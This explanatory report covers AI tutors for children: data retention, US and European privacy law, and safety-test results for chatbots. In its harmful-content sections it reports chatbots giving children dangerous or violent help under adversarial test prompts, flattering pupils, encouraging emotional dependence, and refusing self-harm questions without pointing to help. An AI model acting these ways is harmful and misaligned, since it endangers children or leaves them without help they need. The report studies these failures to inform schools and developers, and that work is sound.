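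These figures overstate the risk that a stranger could identify a 12-year-old. Wen and Li used an LLM to write their interviews from facts about adults who had described themselves online. When they tried to trace 1,250 real interviews, they could verify a match for only 43, or 3.4 percent. Few children have a public career history to match. A child is more likely to be identified by a classmate, relative or member of staff who already knows about the hospital and the diabetes and would not need AI to recognise the writer.

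### How much data adapting requires

An AI tutor that keeps no data between sessions might set exercises that are too easy, or explain a mistake the pupil corrected last week. Khan Academy's experiments with Khanmigo suggest that information about a pupil's earlier skills helps a little, so deleting all data would reduce learning slightly.

The most useful data for choosing exercises is often the least sensitive. Knowledge tracing needs only one number for each skill. A company could update that number after each chat and then delete the text. In simulations for the Taipei trial, the algorithm chose difficulty almost as well without information from students' chats.

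Deleting the text has other drawbacks. If the developers later decide that "negative coefficients" is really two skills, they cannot use the deleted chats to estimate each one. If a child is upset by something the tutor said, a teacher or parent cannot check what it was. A reasonable compromise is to keep chats for a few weeks and skill estimates for the school year, and to let pupils see and correct any profile.

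The choice of what to keep is easier for interests and disabilities. The evidence that football-themed problems improve learning is weak, so there is little reason to keep a permanent list of a child's hobbies. A note of what helps a pupil can replace a record of their diagnosis, although it may hint at the diagnosis. Eedi's second trial may show how much records of past performance add to learning in maths.

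### Who is responsible under the law

American and European laws divide the duties between school and company in different ways:

| Law | School's main duties | Company's main duties |
|---|---|---|
| FERPA (US) | Control how the company uses records; give parents access | Use records only for the school's purpose; don't pass them on without authority |
| COPPA (US, children under 13) | None directly, but it may consent for parents in some cases | Obtain consent, limit retention, keep data secure |
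| GDPR and UK GDPR | Decide why and how to use the data, assess the risks, report serious breaches | Follow the school's instructions, keep data secure, tell the school about breaches |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Supervise the system, inform pupils, keep its logs | Manage risks, test and document the system, design it for human oversight |

#### United States

FERPA, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, applies to schools that receive money from the federal education department. These schools normally need a parent's written consent to release a pupil's education records, but they may share them with "school officials", who can include online services (Congressional Research Service, *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)*, 2026). *Statement of Cody Venzke* (2025), written for the American Civil Liberties Union, lists three conditions for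 an outside company. It must do work that school staff would otherwise do, handle the records under the school's direct control, and use the data only for the original purpose. A company that trained its general products on pupils' chats would have difficulty meeting the third condition.

FERPA covers records that relate directly to a pupil and that the school, or someone acting for it, "maintains". Chats saved under a pupil's account probably qualify, but a message that the tutoring company deletes within seconds may not, because the Supreme Court has compared maintained records to papers in a school's filing cabinet. Parents can ask to inspect these records, and schools have up to 45 days to provide them (Cole, 2021, *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)*). A school may therefore break the law if it cannot retrieve old chats that a parent requests from the company's systems.

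Families cannot sue under FERPA. The U.S. Department of Education enforces the law, and its ultimate penalty is to withhold funds from the school. The department can also put pressure on companies. In a letter to Instructure after the Canvas breach, the department (2026) wrote that FERPA violations "likely occurred", criticised what it understood to be an agreement to pay a ransom, and asked for documents including the company's policies on AI.

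The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) imposes duties on companies and would cover the 12-year-old's message. The FTC's amended rule took effect in June 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of it. Companies must have a written retention policy and may not keep children's data indefinitely. They also need separate parental consent to share the data with third parties, unless the sharing is integral to the service. Sending a message to the model provider for a reply is probably integral to an LLM tutor, but the FTC has said that sharing data to train AI is not.

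The FTC has long let schools consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for education. It considered writing this into the amended COPPA rule but left it out, so schools still rely on guidance. COPPA covers only children under 13 and generally does not cover non-profits such as Khan Academy. State laws and school contracts fill some of these gaps.

#### European Union and United Kingdom

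Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK GDPR, a school that assigns an AI tutor is usually the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data. The company that provides it is usually the "processor", which acts on the school's instructions. If the company uses the chats for its own purposes, such as developing other products, it becomes a controller too and needs its own legal basis. A controller must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

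Health data gets extra protection under both versions of the GDPR. This creates a problem for schools using a chat tutor, because a pupil can mention ADHD medication even if the school has decided not to ask about health. Telling pupils not to share health information will help only a little. Schools should plan for these disclosures in the risk assessment they make before adopting the tutor.

The UK children's code sets 15 standards for online services that under-18s are likely to use. The standards include collecting as little data as possible and switching profiling off by default unless there is a compelling reason for it. The code covers an AI tutor that families sign up for directly. It does not apply to schools or to a company that only follows a school's instructions, but it can apply if the company helps decide how to use the data.

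#### The EU AI Act

Since February 2, 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and universities, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing patterns. A tutor may not use a webcam to detect that a pupil is bored, but the European Commission's guidelines do not extend the ban to inferring mood from text alone. For example, an LLM tutor may offer encouragement when a pupil writes "i hate this".

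The Act also classes some education software as high-risk, including systems that evaluate what pupils have learned, even if the result only guides what they study next. An adaptive tutor that estimates skills and chooses exercises closely fits that description, but a chatbot that only answers questions may not. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment now in force has moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

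Once the rules apply, companies and schools will have to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, generally for at least six months. That could conflict with a school's wish to delete chats after a few weeks. A developer can reduce the conflict by logging the skill estimate, the exercise chosen and the time, but not the pupil's words.

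## Harmful content: how often it occurs and what prevents it

When a 12-year-old tells an AI tutor that their mum is back in hospital and the ADHD medication has run out, the company has to keep the message private and the tutor has to answer it. A good reply would urge the child to tell a teacher or another trusted adult today, then offer to go back to the lesson. It would be harmful if the tutor suggested a different medicine, promised to keep the secret or ignored the message.

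Most published failure rates come from general chatbots, or from general models that researchers told to act as tutors. The first Eedi trial counted harmful messages from an AI tutor used in schools and reported none, but human tutors approved every message before pupils saw it.

Most of the rates also come from stress tests, in which nearly every message is risky. Suppose 100 of every million messages to a tutor concern something serious, and the tutor mishandles half of those. In ordinary use it would mishandle only one message in 20,000, but its failure rate in a stress test would be 50 percent, which is the figure that matters for a child in trouble.

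### Sexual, violent and dangerous material

In *EduZone*, Park, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten general models, including six small ones that anyone can download. An LLM played students and teachers who hid a harmful aim inside an ordinary school request. They counted a failure whenever a model helped with that aim, even if it added a warning. Models failed 30 percent of the time when the request came in a single message, and 54 percent when the LLM playing the user could adapt its approach over several messages. Overall failure rates ranged from 11 percent for GPT-5.6-Luna to 63 percent for Qwen3-8B.

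| Harm | Average failure rate |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | 20% |
| All harmful content, including violence, drugs and self-harm | 33% |
| Bias and hate speech | 28% |
| False or misleading content (smaller sample) | 46% |
| Helping a student to cheat | 80% |

The result in the last row is unsurprising, because developers have trained models for years not to produce sexual content, whereas general assistants are designed to write essays on request. It is still a good reason not to use a general chatbot as a tutor for pupils.

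Tests with children's accounts have found high rates too. In 2025, researchers posing as 13-year-olds got harmful answers from ChatGPT about half the time, usually after a warning, according to PBS News' *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). In a March 2026 test, testers used accounts for 13-year-olds to ask ten general chatbots about planning violent attacks. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight of the ten gave help. Perplexity helped in every test and Meta AI in 97 percent.

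At least one product sold as a tutor has failed in a similar way. ArnoldIT's *AI and Kids* (2025), a blog post about a Forbes investigation, says that the homework app SchoolGPT gave reporters instructions for making an illegal drug. This second-hand account gives no failure rate, so it shows only that such failures can happen.

### Self-harm

Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, rated Google's AI search features an "unacceptable risk" in July 2026, after more than 2,600 test interactions using accounts for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results, missed 29 percent of explicit statements about suicide and half of the indirect ones, according to *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds* (Grabenstein, 2026). Google called the queries contrived and said it could not reproduce many of the responses.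 AI Overview is a search feature rather than a tutor, but pupils can reach it on school laptops, and neither they nor their schools can switch it off.

Refusing to answer can also fail a child. For example, replying "I can't help with that" to a child who says they want to hurt themselves doesn't tell them where to get help. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested 13 general models on 500 questions typical of children aged 7 to 11. When nothing in the question suggested a child was asking, 84 percent of the replies about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance.

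Other tests give that reply a high score. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) graded models on 500 prompts about risks to children. Its graders accepted 99.9 percent of the responses from a dummy program that answered every prompt with a one-line refusal. A school that sees a high safety score should therefore ask whether the test penalised unhelpful refusals.

### False teaching and flattery

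EduZone's 46 percent rate for false content comes from requests designed to elicit it, so it does not measure how often models make mistakes in ordinary lessons. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) examined teaching more directly by having 11 general models tutor maths, physics and chemistry, with student messages written to provoke bad teaching. The rate of "pedagogical" failures rose from 17.7 percent in single exchanges to 77.8 percent in longer conversations.

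That figure covers only one of 11 kinds of harm, apparently the one for over-trust, dependence and emotional attachment. Across all 11 kinds, the average rise was only 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the subject. The definition of harm is also broad. If a student asks whether x = 2 solves 3x + 5 = 20, a tutor that replies with the right answer and full working counts as unsafe. Some of these replies may teach well, since immediate explanations worked better than hints in the experiment by Cao and colleagues.

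Flattery harms pupils in a different way, by making them more confident in their mistakes. A tutor might, for example, say "great thinking!" to a pupil who answers x = 4 when the correct answer is x = −4. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* describes a 2026 test of 11 apps, in which an LLM posed as children aged 10 to 17 and another LLM graded the conversations. Of 1,144 conversations, 47 percent failed. How much an app flattered the child predicted its safety better than any other behaviour the testers examined.

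Eleven apps are too few to make that ranking reliable. In *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, Herlin reports a different best predictor from an earlier KORA test of 32 general models: how often a model suggested talking to a parent, teacher or other trusted adult. The test of apps also found that apps built for school handled conversations more safely than companion and assistant apps. This is the most direct evidence that school products are safer, though only a few of the 11 can have been school products.

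### Emotional dependence

Even the strongest models in these tests had trouble with children who were becoming attached to them. On CAREBench's prompts about emotional dependence, Claude Fable 5 failed 17 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 failed 44 percent. When a child wanted the AI to replace a therapist, Claude Fable 5 failed 26 percent of the time, although its overall failure rate was only 2 percent. The overall rate is a poor guide for schools because eight of the 12 categories concern people who want to use AI to harm a child, which seldom happens in lessons.

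Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three LLMs that graded the responses, had 70 percent of the weight, and both Claude models tested did well. However, the LLMs' grades matched parents' judgements about as often as parents agreed with each other, so bias towards Claude models is probably not the main reason for their results.

CAREBench uses single messages, and KORA's conversations are short. Dependence develops over weeks, so these tests can detect replies that might encourage it but can't measure how many children become dependent.

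The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents' lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, came to confide in it, and received encouragement and practical help with suicide. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. ChatGPT is a general chatbot, and a single case can't show how often such harm occurs. If his parents' account is right, a filter applied only to his early homework questions would not have detected a problem.

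### Training, instructions, filters and age settings

The first protection is the model's own training. A tutoring company can rarely do much to change that training, but it can choose the model, and newer models are not always safer. In Herlin's results, GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2, and Google's Gemini 3 models scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in CAREBench, GPT-5.5 was much safer than GPT-5.4. A company therefore needs to repeat its safety tests whenever it changes models.

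The company then adds instructions, such as "discuss only algebra" or "send any mention of self-harm to an adult". It can also add content filters, separate programs that check the pupil's message before the model sees it and the reply before the pupil does. Park and colleagues tried both kinds of protection on 260 of their scenarios:

| Protection | Failures, all harms | Failures, harmful content | Failures, cheating and other misconduct |
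|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 42% | 32% | 54% |
| Telling the model it is an educational assistant | 38% | 28% | 48% |
| Safety instructions with a list of school harms | 23% | 14% | 33% |
| Best general filter | 24% | 6% | 40% |
| Best filter given the list of school harms | 12% | 3% | 17% |

Simply calling the model an educational assistant achieved little. General filters worked well on the harms they were designed to catch, but let most of the cheating through. The result in the last row is encouraging but may be too favourable, because the researchers gave the filter the same list of harms they had used to write the test. The filter might miss new kinds of harm more often.

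The table also leaves out wrongly blocked lessons. A filter that blocked everything would have a failure rate of zero, but pupils could not ask the tutor about the Holocaust or human reproduction. Developers should test filters on thousands of ordinary lessons as well as on risky requests.

Age settings look like the easiest improvement. When Arif and colleagues told the models they were responding to a child aged 7 to 11, average quality rose by 1.7 points on a five-point scale. In Herlin's test, every model scored higher when told the child's age, with an average gain of 26 points out of 100. However, scores in the five areas of risk that Herlin lists rose by between 8 and 27 points, which suggests a somewhat smaller average.

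A setting helps only if the product uses it. Common Sense Media found that Grok's "kid" mode did not appear to work, according to Education Week (2026). A general chatbot may also have to rely on the age a child gives, but a school already knows its students' ages. It can set up the tutor to send the model a student's age without their name, which also protects privacy.

### Ten thousand alerts for 95 emergencies

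When a filter finds something serious, it can alert an adult. Suppose 100 of a million messages are serious, and the filter catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Not serious | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only one alert in 106 is real, even though the filter sounds accurate. If staff spend three minutes on each alert, they need about 500 hours to find the 95 serious messages, and they will probably be less attentive after a thousand false alarms. If the messages come from 10,000 pupils who each send 100 a year, there is about one alert per pupil per year.

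Reducing false alarms helps the workload far more than catching more cases. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of ordinary messages instead of 1 percent, there would be about 1,100 alerts, and one in 12 would be real. Another option is to have a person or a better model check the alerts first. If this check passed on 90 percent of the real cases and 5 percent of the false alarms, staff would see about 585 alerts, of which about 85 would be real, but the system would miss about 15 serious messages instead of five. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether staff could have dealt with 10,000 alerts.

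School monitoring software, which scanned pupils' accounts before LLM tutors existed, also raises many false alarms. In 2025, the Associated Press analysed about 1,200 incidents that one program, Gaggle, had reported to schools in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials had judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and some were ordinary homework. The remaining share, just over a third, is still much higher than one in 106, probably because Gaggle's staff review alerts before schools see them. The count doesn't include serious messages the software missed, and there appears to be no randomised trial of whether such monitoring reduces self-harm.

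Alerts can also change what pupils write. A pupil who knows that a remark about home may reach the head teacher might get help sooner, or might stop mentioning home. Some will take the problem to a general chatbot on their own phone, where school staff cannot see it. It is better to tell pupils what triggers an alert and who receives it than to monitor them secretly. Pupils monitored secretly would write freely only until one of them found out, and would then trust the school less than if it had told them.

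Who receives an alert matters because the danger may be at home. Arif and colleagues examined 65 replies to children whose parent or relative might be harming them. About a quarter recommended a parent or family member without checking that this person was safe, and only 31 percent explicitly suggested an adult who was not involved. An automatic alert to parents could likewise reach the person harming the child.

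Staff can also review logs, but reading chats at random is almost useless for finding emergencies. In the example, only five serious messages remain among nearly 990,000 unflagged ones, so someone who reads 1,000 of them has about a 0.5 percent chance of finding one. Random reading works for finding common faults, such as muddled explanations or constant flattery. Logs can also reveal patterns across messages, such as a pupil talking to the tutor every night, but keeping logs longer for this purpose increases the damage from a data breach.

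### The UK product standards

The current UK standards for school AI products appear in the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), which applies to England and dates from January 19, 2026. They are guidance, mainly for companies that supply schools, though many of them overlap with duties under data protection and online safety law. For products that pupils use, they include:

- filters that work throughout a conversation, in several languages and with misspellings, and that suit the pupil's age
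- records of messages and replies, with alerts to the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection
- detection of distress, including mentions of self-harm and sudden increases in night-time use, and replies that always direct the pupil to human help
- time limits that pupils cannot override
- no flattery, no pressure to keep chatting and no suggestion that the product is a person
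- hints before solutions, with a full solution only after a genuine attempt

The standards rightly treat dependence and poor teaching as safety problems, and they require alerts to go to a trained member of staff rather than straight to parents. But they set no maximum rate for missed cases or false alarms. A developer could claim that a product generating 10,000 alerts for 95 emergencies meets the requirement to alert staff, although under the standards reports should not overburden staff.

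Little evidence supports some of the detailed rules. Under the standards, products should avoid phrases such as "I think", but in Herlin's results, avoiding human-like behaviour had almost no correlation with a model's overall safety. Avoiding such behaviour may still reduce attachment, an effect that an overall score could hide. In the rule about solutions, the requirement that pupils try first has better support than the prescribed series of hints.

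Nobody appears to have tested whether products that meet the standards harm fewer pupils. The department did consult widely. *Generative AI in Education* (2026), a presentation on the standards, describes literature reviews, interviews with experts and school discussions with more than 1,000 pupils. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* asks for examples of what the standards mean in practice, including imagined scenarios and products. Such examples will help developers interpret the standards but cannot measure the standards' effect on children.

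### State laws on chatbots and minors

American states introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). California's governor signed one of the most important in September. The law is named after Adam Raine and has OpenAI's support. According to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026), it limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the parents, and companies that fail to act could face legal liability.

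The duty to alert parents could save lives, but it has both weaknesses described above. A company that fears liability has a reason to flag anything doubtful, so many parents may get false alarms, and some children are in danger from the parent who would receive the alert.

New York followed in October with a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bans 12 categories of unsafe features for minors, including chatbots that pretend to be human, encourage self-harm or hold lewd conversations. Companies must offer more than one way to check a user's age, at least one of which doesn't require government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

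Both laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. They are aimed mainly at general and companion chatbots, and whether they cover a particular school tutor will depend on their definitions. A school should therefore write the protections it wants into its contract.

### The limits in New York City and Los Angeles

In September 2026, the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of generative AI for the 2026–27 school year. New York City's moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children, from two-year-olds in 2-K to grade 8, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026). The city also bars companion chatbots in every grade. Up to 50,000 high school students can join one of five supervised pilots. One of these uses a maths tutor called Edia for no more than 20 minutes a week. Assistive technology for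 students with disabilities is exempt.

Staff in New York may still use AI to plan lessons, but not to monitor behaviour or assign grades, according to *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. Under the UK standards, by contrast, the tutor itself should monitor for worrying patterns. A company that sells to schools in both places may need two versions of its product.

Los Angeles went further by restricting all of its roughly 378,000 students. Previously, those aged 13 or over could use approved tools after lessons in digital citizenship, K-12 Dive reports. The block applies to district-issued devices. It may be hard to enforce because companies keep adding generative AI to ordinary software, as *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) describes. Both districts also blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 but were moving towards allowing it within months, according to *America’s Two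 Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026).

Mayor Zohran Mamdani defended New York's policy by saying "I have yet to see a study showing that AI is beneficial" for elementary and middle school students, apart from research sponsored by AI companies. This is a little too strong, since the Khanmigo trial found a probable small gain in Tennessee middle schools, though it could not show that the AI caused the gain. The safety case for a pause is reasonable for young children, because general models often fail in tests and there is little data on school tutors.

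A pause could also move the risk elsewhere. Pupils who lose a supervised school tutor may use a general chatbot at home, and the school apps were safer in KORA's test. Neither district has published evidence on whether this is happening. New York expects a report with recommendations in April 2027, but its moratorium began in every elementary and middle school at once, so the city has no similar group of unaffected pupils for comparison. The high school pilots could provide a better comparison if more classes apply than the city can accept. The city could then choose classes by lottery and compare safety incidents, use of other chatbots and test scores between the classes accepted and those turned away.
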